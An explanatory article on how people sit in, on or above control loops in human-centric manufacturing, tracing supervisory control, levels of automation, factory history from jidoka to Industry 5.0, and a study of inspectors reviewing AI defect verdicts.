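# Human roles in, on and above the control loop in human-centric intelligent manufacturing

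## What do "in", "on" and "above the loop" mean in a factory?

Human-centric manufacturing treats workers' needs, abilities and well-being as design aims alongside output. Along with sustainability and resilience, it is one of the aims of Industry 5.0, a programme the European Commission launched in 2021. The earlier programme, Industry 4.0, began in Germany in 2011 and focused on connecting factories through data and cyber-physical systems, which are machines and software that work together to sense, compute and act. Under both programmes, software makes many of a plant's decisions, so someone has to define people's roles. Researchers usually define them by the person's position relative to a control loop. A person in the loop takes part in each decision. A person on the loop watches automation run and steps in on exceptions. A person above the loop sets goals, limits and responsibilities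 for systems that run themselves, and reviews the results afterwards.

### The loop, and the loops around it

A control loop is a cycle in which a system measures a process, compares the result with a target and acts to close the gap. A reflow oven, the machine that solders circuit boards, contains several. One machine prints solder paste onto a bare board, another places the components, and a conveyor carries the board through the heated zones of the oven, where the paste melts and then sets. Each zone has a temperature sensor, a heater and a controller. In the simplest scheme, proportional control, the controller sets the heater by this rule:

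power = usual power + gain × (target − measured temperature)

If the target is 245 °C, the sensor reads 241 °C and the gain is 2 percentage points of power per degree, the controller runs the heater 8 percentage points above its usual level. As the zone warms, the gap and the correction both shrink, until a batch of cold boards comes in and the gap widens again. A controller of this sort might repeat the cycle every 100 milliseconds, with no human involved.

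An engineer chose 245 °C when writing the recipe for a particular product. A production schedule determined which product to make, and a business plan determined the schedule. Planning, scheduling and recipe writing are slower loops, each of which sets the target for a faster one. ISA-95, an international standard for linking business software to plant control systems, sorts the layers into numbered levels. Level 0 is the physical process, Level 1 the sensors and actuators, Level 2 the control systems, Level 3 the management of production work, and Level 4 business planning and logistics.

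| Loop | Typical cycle | ISA-95 level | Measures | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine control | Milliseconds to seconds | 1–2 | Oven temperature, position of a placement head | Heater power, motor current |
| Line supervision | Minutes | 2–3 | Defect rate, stoppages, queues | Machine settings, line speed |
| Scheduling | Hours or days | 3–4 | Progress on orders, stock of components | Which product runs on which line, and when |
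| Business planning | Weeks or months | 4 | Demand, cost, capacity | Volumes, staffing, purchasing |

The boundaries are rough. Scheduling spans two levels because the standard puts the basic plant schedule in Level 4 and the running of a shift in Level 3. What passes between the layers matters more. Sheridan and Hennessy, drawing on earlier work by Rasmussen and Lind, wrote in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984) that goals and specifications pass down, while resources and limitations pass up.

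### What happens if the person does nothing?

A hypothetical electronics plant has eight assembly lines, each making 600 circuit boards an hour, or one every six seconds. Together the lines make 4,800 an hour, or one every three-quarters of a second. An AI camera system at the end of each line inspects every board, and an automated scheduler assigns orders to the lines.

Now suppose a camera flags a board as defective. One question settles which role the person has: what happens if that person does nothing?

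If the inspector is in the loop, the board stays at the inspection station until she confirms or overturns the verdict. Other boards queue behind it while she is away.

If she is on the loop, the system sends the board to scrap unless she intervenes. She watches its decisions on a screen and can overrule one or halt the line.

Above the loop, a quality engineer sets the system's limits in advance, and nobody watches individual verdicts. For example, the system may scrap up to 2 percent of a line's hourly output, which is 12 boards, and the line must stop if scrap reaches that number. The engineer reads the figures at the end of the week. Until then, the system keeps scrapping boards within his limit without any action from him.

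Both on and above the loop, the system acts without waiting for a person's approval, but the safeguard against a bad decision differs. On the loop, the safeguard is a person paying attention at that moment. Above the loop, it is a limit set in advance, which applies even when no one is watching but covers only the failures its author anticipated.

The boundary between "in" and "on" is fairly well settled across fields. For aircraft and spacecraft control, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines a human-in-the-loop system as one that takes no action without a human's approval. In an on-the-loop system, the automated agent acts independently while a person receives status updates and offers guidance. The paper recommends in-the-loop control for discrete decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and on-the-loop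 control where human decisions may come too slowly. Fagan (2022) makes the same distinction for factories in *On the Loop*, a column in a gear-industry magazine, describing an on-the-loop system as one that runs without the human pre-approval that an in-the-loop design requires.

The third role, above the loop, is less settled, and other writers name it differently. The aerospace paper's third category is "out of the loop", where an agent acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance from an operator. A single action by such an agent looks identical to one by a system with a person above the loop. The difference is that the person above the loop has set limits that bind the system, can change them, and is accountable for the results.

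The same test applies to less obvious cases. If a scheduler announces a change and carries it out ten minutes later unless the planner objects, the planner is on the loop, even if the message looks like a request for approval. A camera system that passes clear cases by itself and holds doubtful ones for an inspector puts the inspector on the loop for most boards and in the loop for a few. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of worker sensing and adaptive factory operations, reports a definition of human in the loop as a "supervisory loop" in which the system recommends and the operator keeps the authority to evaluate and execute. Despite the word "supervisory", this is the in-the-loop role, because nothing changes on the line unless someone carries out the recommendation.

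### Which loop?

A label such as "human in the loop" is of little use unless it specifies which loop, because one person can have different roles in different loops. Suppose a plant's process engineer must sign every new oven recipe before a line can use it. He is in the recipe approval loop, where a cycle takes days. The recipe he signs contains the 245 °C target and the permitted range around it, so he is above the loop that adjusts the oven temperature ten times a second. If he takes a week off, new recipes wait but the ovens keep running. He has no role in the scheduling loop.

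DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, makes the same point with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the loop is the whole task of driving, including steering and choosing to switch the system on, the driver is in it. If the loop is only the management of speed and following distance, the same driver in the same car is on it, watching. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, concludes that the military should give up the vocabulary. In a factory, it seems more useful to keep the terms and always specify which loop they refer to and its cycle time.

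The loop that includes a person may even lie outside production. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the idea from a system's operation to the loops of requirements, design, development, deployment, use and governance. Whoever chose the training images for the plant's inspection cameras took part in a development loop, which may have ended months before the cameras inspected their first board. Because of that work, or a quarterly design review, a plant could truthfully advertise human involvement in its AI inspection even if no person takes part in any of the 4,800 verdicts an hour.

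### Supervisory control

DiNapoli finds the phrase "in the loop" in a 1965 report for NASA by M. J. Pedelty, who roughly divided control systems into closed loops without a human in them and systems that included one. This division had no category for a person who was present but outside the loop.

Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues filled the gap with the idea of supervisory control, which they developed from the 1960s onwards. The name comes from an analogy with managing people. A supervisor gives general directions, and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summaries. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. In Sheridan and Hennessy's strict sense, one or more people set initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the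 computer itself closes the control loop through sensors and effectors. Their broader sense also covers a computer that merges data into a summary display, or turns an operator's command into detailed actions, without closing a loop of its own. The oven controllers meet the strict definition, while an inspection screen that combines several camera images into one defect score meets only the broader one.

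The simplest example in their report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, overriding the automatic closing. A layered system, in which one supervisor directs many low-level controllers through one computer, is at the other end of the range. A technician at a screen that covers all eight lines has that supervisor's role.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions, which form a cycle:

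- Plan: decide what the computer should control automatically, and when to shut it down.
- Teach: program those plans into the computer. The 1984 report uses the word "instructing".
- Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments to its settings.
- Intervene: break into the automatic loop to stop a task, start another, handle an emergency or do repairs.
- Learn: draw from experience whatever will improve the next plan.

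These functions run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting feed into each other at very short intervals, intervening leads back to instructing at intermediate ones, and learning leads back to planning only after a long time. Sheridan's supervisor does all five. The later terms in effect split that job, giving the short and intermediate cycles to the person on the loop and the long cycle to the person above it.

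The person in the loop fits the scheme badly because supervisory control, in the strict sense, means supervising a computer that closes the loop by itself, and here the person's approval completes every cycle. The person still performs the five functions, but only for a single case at a time.

| Function | In the loop | On the loop | Above the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Considers the next case | Prepares for the shift | Sets goals, limits and authority (main task) |
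| Teach | Approves or orders each action (main task) | Adjusts settings | Writes the rules that the system must follow |
| Monitor | Examines the case at hand | Watches the running lines (main task) | Reads results afterwards |
| Intervene | Refuses an action | Overrides or stops the system (main task) | Tightens limits or suspends the system |
| Learn | From case to case | From alarms and stoppages | From reviews, which shape the next set of limits |

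### Levels of automation

A second strand of the same research tried to measure how much of a task the machine does. The best-known levels of automation come from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater machines. The ten levels range from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing the whole job without having to report it. Levels 5 and 6 matter most here because the do-nothing test separates them. At level 5 the computer carries out an action if the person approves, while at level 6 it informs the person in time to stop the action and otherwise goes ahead.

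No level on the scale corresponds to "above the loop", because the scale rates how a person and a computer share one action and leaves out who set the goal or what limits the action must respect. For example, the plant's camera system might scrap boards at level 7, acting first and reporting afterwards, until it reaches the twelfth board in an hour, then drop to level 5 and wait for approval. The engineer who wrote that rule is above the loop at both levels.

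Coarser scales make these roles even harder to tell apart. *Classification of cyber-physical production systems applications* (2018) uses "full" for the level at which the production system can make all necessary decisions and the human only supervises. That description would fit a technician ready to press the stop button and, more loosely, a manager who later reads a report.

A single number also can't describe a system whose functions are automated to different degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, assign separate levels of automation to acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. In the plant's camera inspection, the cameras photograph every board automatically, and the analysis that produces a defect score is also fully automatic. An inspector might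 then choose to scrap, repair or release each flagged board, which keeps decision selection mostly human, and a motorised gate moves the board once she has chosen. She is in the loop for every flagged board even though the other three functions are highly automated. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work instead of merely replacing it, and can create new demands for coordination.

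### How "on the loop" spread

The term "on the loop" spread largely through the armed forces, which were under pressure to act faster. Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions* quoted a US Air Force plan for unmanned aircraft up to 2047, which foresaw people moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker explained that a pilot would be in charge of a fleet of small aircraft that largely ran by themselves, instead of controlling a single aircraft. He added that a human would still make the decisions on airstrikes. The pilot is therefore on the loop for flying, while a person remains in the loop for strike decisions.

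Two documents of 2012 made the terms more precise. Human Rights Watch, in a report against autonomous weapons that DiNapoli cites, classed weapons as in-the-loop if they deliver force only on a human command, on-the-loop if a human operator can override them, and out-of-the-loop if they need no human input. A US Department of Defense directive of the same year, since replaced by the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defined autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. According to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the 2012 definition expressly included "human-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override but which need no further input to act. Under that definition, the ability to stop a machine did not make it less autonomous, and the same reasoning applies to the cameras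 that the inspector can overrule.

By 2022 Fagan was using the terms for manufacturing, and reasoned in much the same way that faster automation would put more people on the loop. The stakes are different, since a wrongly scrapped circuit board is a small loss, but speed limits the time for human approval here too. If a board arrives every six seconds, an inspector who must approve them all has at most six seconds for each.

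### What makes a factory complex

All three roles get harder as a plant grows more complex. Sheridan and Hennessy considered a control system more complex when it has more levels, more subsystems at each level, longer delays before information or commands arrive, more uncertainty about how subsystems relate, and more coupling between them. For a factory, it is enough to consider the number of parts, the coupling between them, speed, and product variety.

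The number of parts in a system and the coupling between them need to be considered together. When eight production lines share one component store and one scheduler, a stoppage on line 3 can change what line 7 makes next. Eight lines form 28 possible pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2), and sixteen form 120, but none of those pairs would matter if every line had its own components and customers.

The faster a process runs, the more a delay in noticing a fault matters. Five minutes hardly matters to a weekly plan, but on one assembly line it affects 50 boards, or 400 if all eight of the plant's lines have the same fault.

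Product variety adds to uncertainty, which is on the 1984 list, although variety itself is not. A line that makes *n* products can face *n* × (*n* − 1) different changeovers from one product to another. With five products there are 20, few enough for an experienced technician to have seen them all. A line with fifty products has 2,450 possible changeovers, and many of those that come up will be new to the technician on shift.

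These are features of the plant and leave out the people. Sheridan and Hennessy doubted that anyone could define the complexity of such a system without considering what its operators and computers know about it. The same eight lines are more complicated for a planner in her first week than for a technician who helped install them.

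## How has the human role been described from one manufacturing paradigm to the next?

Factories had people in, on and above the control loop long before anyone named these positions. Histories of manufacturing usually describe a series of paradigms, each with its own view of the worker's role. The planners of Industry 4.0 retrospectively numbered three earlier industrial revolutions, based on steam-powered machines, electrified mass production, and electronics. Jidoka, Toyota's approach to automation, has no number, although it is one of the most influential ideas about the worker's role.

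### Manual and mechanised work

In manual work, the worker is the controller. A weaver at a hand loom throws the shuttle, sees that a thread has broken and stops to tie it. She measures, compares and corrects, and she also supplies the power. Mechanisation took over the power first. A machinist at a belt-driven lathe no longer turned the metal himself, but he still measured it, checked it against the drawing and moved the cutting tool.

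Workshops of this kind are the first of five scenarios in the evolution of factory control that Cimini, Pirola and colleagues describe in *A Human-in-the-loop manufacturing control architecture for the next generation of production systems*. Each operator runs a machine that cannot communicate with other machines, and the operators coordinate by talking or on paper, so each has only a partial view of production. The second scenario adds separate computer systems for departments such as the warehouse, but the operators still control their machines directly.

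Mechanisation also created the dull job of watching machines. A simple power loom keeps weaving after a thread breaks, and ruins the cloth unless somebody stops it. The person watching the loom was on the loop, in today's terms, and the earliest form of jidoka was an attempt to eliminate that job.

### Jidoka

In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda developed a power loom that stopped by itself when the weft, the crosswise thread, broke. Toyota traces jidoka to his looms and loosely translates the word as "automation with a human touch". When a machine detects an abnormality, it stops, a display board called an andon lights up, and a worker comes to deal with the problem. Workers can also stop the line by pulling a cord. Toyota says work does not resume until someone has resolved the problem.

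Baudin (2015) argues in *Jidoka isn’t just about “stop and fix”* that stopping is only part of jidoka. Toyoda's Type-G loom of 1924 also changed its own shuttles, so it needed less help in normal running. Baudin takes jidoka to mean working out how to use people effectively with automated systems, which goes further than separating the two.

The separation did change jobs, though. In an interview in Kevin Meyer's *TPS and Jidoka*, a Mr Harada says that Taiichi Ohno, who later shaped Toyota's production system, came to the car company from the loom business after the Second World War. Ohno was used to seeing one woman run many looms and thought it strange to see one man at each machine tool. He had operators walk between two machines and keep both running, then three, then four.

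Under jidoka, a machine needs nobody while it runs normally. Once it has stopped, it stays stopped until someone acts, which is an unusual default and puts the worker in the loop for the restart. Suppose a solder-paste printer in the hypothetical electronics plant goes out of alignment and nobody comes for five minutes. With jidoka, the line loses the time it needs to make 50 boards. If the line keeps running by default, it makes 50 bad boards, and the plant loses the materials as well as the time.

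The safeguard works only for abnormalities that the machine can detect. Toyota therefore has workers learn to do the job well by hand, remove waste from it and establish what counts as abnormal before engineers build the work and the checks into a machine. On this view, needing a person to watch the machine afterwards is a sign that something is wrong. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) cites a blunt version of this view from Krijnen (2007), who took human supervision of an automated system as evidence of poor maintenance and poor organisation of work.

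### Computer-integrated manufacturing and the lights-out factory

In the 1980s, manufacturers began to connect design, planning and machine control through shared computer systems, an approach called computer-integrated manufacturing. Some hoped to remove people from production. General Motors pursued a "lights-out factory" under Roger Smith, its chief executive from 1981. Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) describes it as a plant that could run with only a security guard inside.

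Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* estimates that GM spent $40–45 billion, while Lean Blog gives $90 billion over ten years. Neither figure measures spending on automation alone. Assembly Magazine describes a $40 billion capital programme that included many new assembly plants, and GM's own finance chief described $45 billion as spending on the car business since 1980.

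The Hamtramck plant in Detroit is the best-known example. It opened in 1985 at a cost of $500 million, with 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles, according to University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*. The analyst Maryann Keller, cited in IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile*, reported that painting robots sprayed each other, lines stood still for hours while technicians debugged software, and faulty computer instructions put body parts on the wrong cars. According to University of Texas at Austin's *Results*, the monitoring computers produced more data than the workers supervising the robots had time to read, so the workers couldn't adjust the robots in time.

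GM then removed some of the equipment. Larry Tibbitts, the plant manager, told IndustryWeek that taking out unproved and misapplied technology improved production, but he gave more credit to involving employees. When assemblers reviewed two new Cadillac models, their suggestions led to almost 300 modifications. Defects per vehicle fell by 73 percent between 1986 and 1991, and the plant reported a 65 percent improvement in productivity. These figures come from a profile of an award winner. Because the plant changed its technology, product designs and treatment of workers in the same years, the figures don't show how much of the gain came from having fewer robots.

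Comparisons with Toyota need similar care. A Tuck School of Business case study reports that in 1986 GM made 11.7 cars per employee, Ford 16.1 and Toyota 57.7. But GM made over two-thirds of its own parts, while Toyota bought many of its parts from other companies, whose workers are not counted. Research by Marvin Lieberman and Rajeev Dhawan, cited in the case study, is more informative because it tracks change over time. It found that GM's plant productivity, already behind Toyota's, declined further between 1984 and 1991, when the investment should have been paying off.

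GM also had a different model in NUMMI, its joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California. Toyota managers took over an old GM plant there without filling it with robots. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Failure Reasons*, they simplified job classifications, organised workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line.

Robert Lutz, an executive at several American carmakers, thought the lights-out plan rested on an accounting mistake. He told Tuck School of Business that companies "were getting rid of direct labor but replacing it with indirect labor". The technicians who kept the automated plant running cost more than the hourly workers they replaced. People had moved from production loops to programming, maintenance and repair loops.

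### Rosenbrock's objection

Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester, objected to this direction on other grounds. *Humans are Not Machines* (Lu, Sastre Adrados et al., 2021) quotes a principle from his 1990 book, that "humans should never be subservient to machines and automation". He did not oppose automation as such and worked on the alternative himself, which *Designing human-centred technology* (Rosenbrock, 1989) presented as a cross-disciplinary project in computer-aided manufacturing.

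The same computer-controlled lathe can give a machinist different roles. In one arrangement, a programmer in an office writes the cutting program, and the machinist loads the metal and presses "stop" if something goes wrong. In another, the machinist writes the program at the lathe, tries it and corrects it. The lathe does the same amount of the cutting in both cases, but the first machinist mostly waits, while the second plans the work and teaches the machine.

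The European Communities funded a project on this approach, "Human centred CIM systems", under their ESPRIT research programme. Felix Rauner and his co-authors based it on "social shaping", the idea that social purposes and technical possibilities together determine what a technology becomes. On this view, computers do not dictate any particular division of work. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes a prototype for companies that make products in small and medium batches, with networked personal computers and a focus on the shop floor. It also records the project's claim to have proved the approach flexible and robust by demonstrating programming, planning and scheduling alongside conventional automation. Such a demonstration can show that a system works, but not whether it works better than another design.

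Ristic, Slatter and colleagues (1989) made a more commercial argument in *A Human-Centred Approach to the Design of Advanced Manufacturing Systems*. They contended that designing a system around its technology has unforeseen effects on people and organisations, which can seriously impair the system's performance. Hamtramck fits that description well. If an unmanned plant ran perfectly, their argument would give no reason to object to it, but Rosenbrock's principle would still apply to anyone whose job was to serve its machines.

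### Industry 4.0

Cimini and colleagues' third scenario is the computerised factory of the late twentieth century, in which a central system collects information and coordinates everyone. This system optimises well but responds slowly to events on the shop floor. In the fourth scenario, machines communicate and negotiate with each other, and in the fifth, which corresponds to Industry 4.0, people and machines share live data through the cloud. Machines can now make some decisions among themselves, so a person may supervise equipment that she used to control directly.

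Cimini and colleagues criticise engineers for usually treating the operator, for years, as an outside supervisor who dealt with whatever the software couldn't handle. They borrow the name "magic human" for this imagined operator, who is always available and always makes the right decision. Putting the operator on the loop instead of in it does not help, because both approaches tend to involve the operator only once there is a problem.

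They instead count what people contribute all the time, under four headings adapted from earlier work by Nunes and colleagues. In the electronics plant, a technician might notice a burnt smell that no sensor detects (data acquisition), work out that an oven fan is failing (state inference) and replace it (actuation). If a wearable sensor detects that she is tired and the line slows down, her condition has changed the system's behaviour (state influencing). State influencing differs from the other three because she contributes without deciding anything.

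"Operator 4.0" is another name for the worker in such a factory. Romero, Bernus and Noran introduced the term in a 2016 conference paper that describes a "symbiosis" of people and automation. The aim is to extend what the worker can do with technology such as an exoskeleton for lifting, augmented-reality glasses for repairs or software that analyses production data.

### Tesla in 2018

Not everyone in this period wanted to extend workers' abilities. Before Tesla began mass production of its Model 3 car, Elon Musk argued that people on the line would slow it to "people speed", as BGR reports. By April 2018 he had changed his mind and wrote that "humans are underrated", as Korosec (2018) reports in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*. He said that the robots had sometimes slowed production and that Tesla had scrapped a complex network of conveyor belts that was not working.

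The company's letter to shareholders was more specific. Tesla (2018) admitted to "adding too much automation too quickly" and said it had reduced it in portions of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials, and two steps of general assembly. Semi-automated lines and improvements to the original ones had largely cleared the battery bottleneck. Tesla had made 2,270 Model 3s in its best week, against a weekly target of about 5,000. The company still called automation "very successful" in most of the car's production, and said the manual steps were temporary, until full automation could take over again. Tesla had reasons to present automation favorably to its investors, but the short list of changes doesn't amount to a general retreat from robots.

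GM and Tesla both automated processes before making them reliable, the reverse of Toyota's sequence. Their cases are therefore better evidence about when to automate than about how many robots a factory should have. Phil Benton, a former president of Ford, drew much the same lesson from GM, saying that consistent manufacturing has to come before automation. Neither company's cutback permanently settled how much to automate. GM has since installed about 50 new robot arms at the Hamtramck plant, now called Factory Zero, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *GM Installs Robots At Flagship EV Factory After Laying Off 1,300 Workers*.

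### Industry 5.0 and human-cyber-physical systems

A human-cyber-physical system is a model of a cyber-physical system that also includes the people who work in it. Chinese researchers were developing the idea before the launch of Industry 5.0. In *Human-Centered Intelligent Manufacturing*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2020) describe people as the designers, operators, supervisors and beneficiaries of the whole system. Their list includes customers, as well as the developers who choose the software's models and rules and who would not appear in a diagram of the shop floor.

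Wang and colleagues doubt that every factory should be unmanned. Building aircraft and ships is complicated and still depends on experience, and small companies often can't afford to rebuild a line around conventional robots. Wang and colleagues would have people do the work that needs flexibility and touch, and robots do the repetitive work.

Piardi, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Role of digital technologies to enhance the human integration*, describe people and machines as working more closely together with each paradigm. In Industry 3.0, they shared a workspace but did not work on the same task at the same time. Industry 4.0 synchronised their work. In Industry 5.0, machines are supposed to sense a person's preferences, needs and emotions and adapt to them. Romero and Stahre's "Operator 5.0" (2021) adds resilience, both the worker's own and the ability to keep production going when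 technology fails.

Much of this describes a goal. Lu and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had reported little work on systems that put human benefit at the centre of optimisation. They thought Rosenbrock's ideal was finally within reach, through machines that understand their human partners and help them on demand. But they also expected such systems to track and optimise workers' physical and emotional state constantly, which is in tension with Rosenbrock's concern about who was in charge. A line that slows down when a wristband detects fatigue may be easier on the worker, but she becomes another thing the control system measures, and she may have no say in setting its target.

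### What counts as the third role?

Researchers who classify human roles in these systems mostly agree about the person who works directly with the process, but they differ over who else to include.

| Classification | Direct role | Supervisory role | Further role | Basis of the distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cimini and colleagues | Operator in the physical layer, working with machines | "Man-on-the-loop", who monitors and intervenes when required | Decision-maker in the cyber layer, working through data and simulations | Where the person meets the system |
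| Piardi and colleagues | Human in the loop, at the operational level | Included in the direct role | Human in the mesh, at the managerial level | Level of the organisation |
| Lou and colleagues | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human in the society | Apparently, links with technology versus links between people |
| Madni, as Wang and colleagues report | Control with a human in the loop | Monitoring a system with no human in its loop | Monitoring and guiding such a system | How much the person steers |

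Cimini and colleagues' "social human-in-the-loop" architecture has three layers. The physical layer contains machines and the people who work with them. The cyber layer contains data, planning software and digital models of the equipment, along with the people who use them. The control layer sits between the two and contains software agents that represent the physical objects and negotiate with each other. The third role belongs to the person in the cyber layer, who studies a model of the factory and sends decisions down. In a strictly hierarchical factory, that person decides and the operator carries out the decision. The architecture also allows the operator to use the same analytical tools and decide on the spot. The proposal is theoretical, and Cimini and colleagues say it still needs an industrial pilot.

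The "human in the mesh" in that cyber layer comes from work by Fantini and colleagues, which Piardi and colleagues develop. They divide decision-making into four phases: detecting a situation, determining what to do, doing it, and describing what happened. People in the loop and in the mesh go through all four. In the loop, an operator detects a malfunction, chooses a response, repairs the machine and records the repair. In the mesh, a manager spots a worsening trend, analyses its causes, launches a new schedule and explains the deviation. The scheme has no separate role on the loop because it counts managing alarms as part of an operator's work in the loop.

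By the do-nothing test, the manager in the mesh is often not above the loop. If the new schedule takes effect only when she launches it, she has moved to the slower scheduling loop, but she is still in the loop. She would be above it only if the scheduler issued its own plans within limits she had set.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Cyber-Physical System for Industry 5.0*, keep the first two terms and make "human-in-the-society" the third. Their review covers design, production and service, and includes crowdsourcing among the supporting technologies. It considers how people interact with each other as well as with technology. The third role therefore seems to extend the focus from one person and one system to many people working together. A customer who contributes to a product's design could have this role without any authority over a production line.

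None of these classifications has a category called "above the loop". Madni's monitor who also guides the system is the closest in function, but guiding may include intervening during operation as well as setting limits in advance. The term "above the loop" has no settled meaning in manufacturing, so a company that uses it in a job description or safety case should state what the person may decide and when.

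### Do the roles replace one another?

In the sequence from manual work to Industry 5.0, earlier human roles can continue alongside later ones rather than giving way to them. During one shift at the electronics plant, the same board may depend on four people: a worker who solders an awkward connector by hand, a technician called when a placement machine runs out of components and stops, an inspector who watches the camera system's verdicts and overrules one, and a quality engineer who last month limited the system to scrapping 12 boards an hour.

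Real factories also combine different levels of automation. Tesla combined automated, semi-automated and manual steps in one production system. Toyota uses the andon even on lines without equipment, where workers pull the cord to report a problem with their own work. Cimini and colleagues found that real uses of their fourth scenario, in which machines negotiate with one another, were limited and mainly concerned planning and scheduling. A factory might therefore have highly automated scheduling while people still run the lines by hand.

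Some jobs have largely disappeared, such as standing beside a single machine in case it fails. But the number of loops seems to grow, because each time a factory automates one, somebody has to program it, repair it and decide what it should aim for, and those tasks have loops of their own. The history is better evidence for a change in how many people hold each role than for a steady move from "in" to "above" the loop. The steps can also reverse, as they did when Tesla put people back into work it had automated at the former NUMMI plant in Fremont.

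### Two objections to the loop as a scale

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the language of loops does more harm than good. The title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to mentioning a human to make a system look safe. In their view, the phrase "in the loop" confuses two meanings. Keeping a colleague in the loop means giving him information without expecting him to act, while a control loop also sends instructions back to the process. They say most AI decision systems have no such return path, so the metaphor hides what the person does.

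The vagueness can help companies legally. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company gains by being able to say that a person was involved. But adding a person doesn't guarantee a better decision. Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination lost performance where the AI was better than the person and gained where it was not.

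The best reply is that factories do have control loops. Wilson and colleagues accept this. They reproduce a diagram from Sheridan's work and say it shows a real human-in-the-loop system, because sensors and actuators connect the person to a physical process. When a technician reads an oven temperature and changes the setting, she changes the temperature she measured. But the reply doesn't cover everything in a plant. If a camera system scraps defective boards and nobody uses the results to correct the solder-paste printer, the system sorts boards without controlling the printing. Calling the inspector "in the loop" would then wrongly suggest that she influences quality.

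Even when a person really is in the loop, the label doesn't cover what Wilson and colleagues would ask about, which is what she can see, when she can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. An inspector who has to approve every flagged board but sees only a defect score passes the do-nothing test for being in the loop, yet may have no basis for disagreeing with the score.

Wilson and colleagues report that Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, dislikes the phrase "human in the loop" because it treats the machine as central and people as peripheral, and that he would rather have people at the centre and computers in the loop. In a 2020 paper he also rejected the idea that more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions, so a system can be high on both. For example, a digital camera sets focus and exposure automatically,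 but the photographer chooses the picture, sees a preview and can change the settings.

All four combinations of high or low automation and high or low human control can occur in the electronics plant. A skilled repairer with a soldering iron has little automation and a lot of control. A worker who solders the same joint every six seconds, following fixed instructions at the conveyor's pace, has little of either. A camera system with sealed settings has high automation and leaves people little control. If the inspector can see why the system flagged a board, adjust its threshold and stop the line, automation and control are both high. Rosenbrock also objected to a single scale from manual to automatic, which would put the repairer and the conveyor worker in the same place even though the repairer makes nearly all the decisions and the conveyor worker almost none.

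Shneiderman is right that a system as a whole can combine high human control with high automation, but each single action still requires a choice between them. When a camera flags a board, the gate either waits for the inspector or it doesn't. The system can have both because people exercise control before or after the action, by choosing the threshold or stopping the line. Jidoka combined the two in this way long before anyone drew them as dimensions. The loom wove without help, but once a thread broke, it could not start again until a person had tied it.

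## What does a person in the loop do, and when does that stop working?

A person in the loop supplies something the system needs before it can finish a cycle. At the electronics plant, that might be permission to scrap a board, a verdict on a doubtful one, a label for a training image, or a demonstration of how to plug in a cable. Permissions and verdicts go into the production loop, where the board is held until they arrive. Labels and demonstrations go into a training loop, which improves the inspection model or teaches a robot a new task. Any of these can fail if the person has too little time or stops using her own judgement.

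### Approving a recommendation

An approval gate is a point that a system cannot pass without a person's consent. In the plant's camera inspection, software would turn the AI model's defect score into a recommendation, such as "scrap", for the inspector to approve or refuse. She is useful because she has information the model lacks. For example, she may know that a supplier has changed the colour of a capacitor, so a part that looks wrong is correct.

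*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this job at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Workers had up to 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing or wrong component. With each image, they saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the AI had detected a possible fault. The analysis covers 48 of the 56 participants, leaving out six who ran out of time and two who approved every board.

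The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Someone who approved everything would be right on about 86 percent of the images but have a balanced accuracy of only 50 percent.

| Who decided | Balanced accuracy | Defective boards caught |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95.6% | 92.9% |
| Workers with the score | 88.6% | 82.0% |
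| Workers with the score and heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% |

Workers who saw only the score, without heatmaps, did worse than the AI would have done alone, mostly because they distrusted the AI. Judging by the published rates, the AI was wrong about roughly five of the 200 images, missing two defects and raising about three false alarms. These workers overruled it in 6.5 percent of the cases it got right, or about 13 mistakes each. They accepted its verdict in 13.6 percent of the cases it got wrong, or less than one mistake each. With heatmaps, mistaken overrulings fell from 13 to about three per worker.

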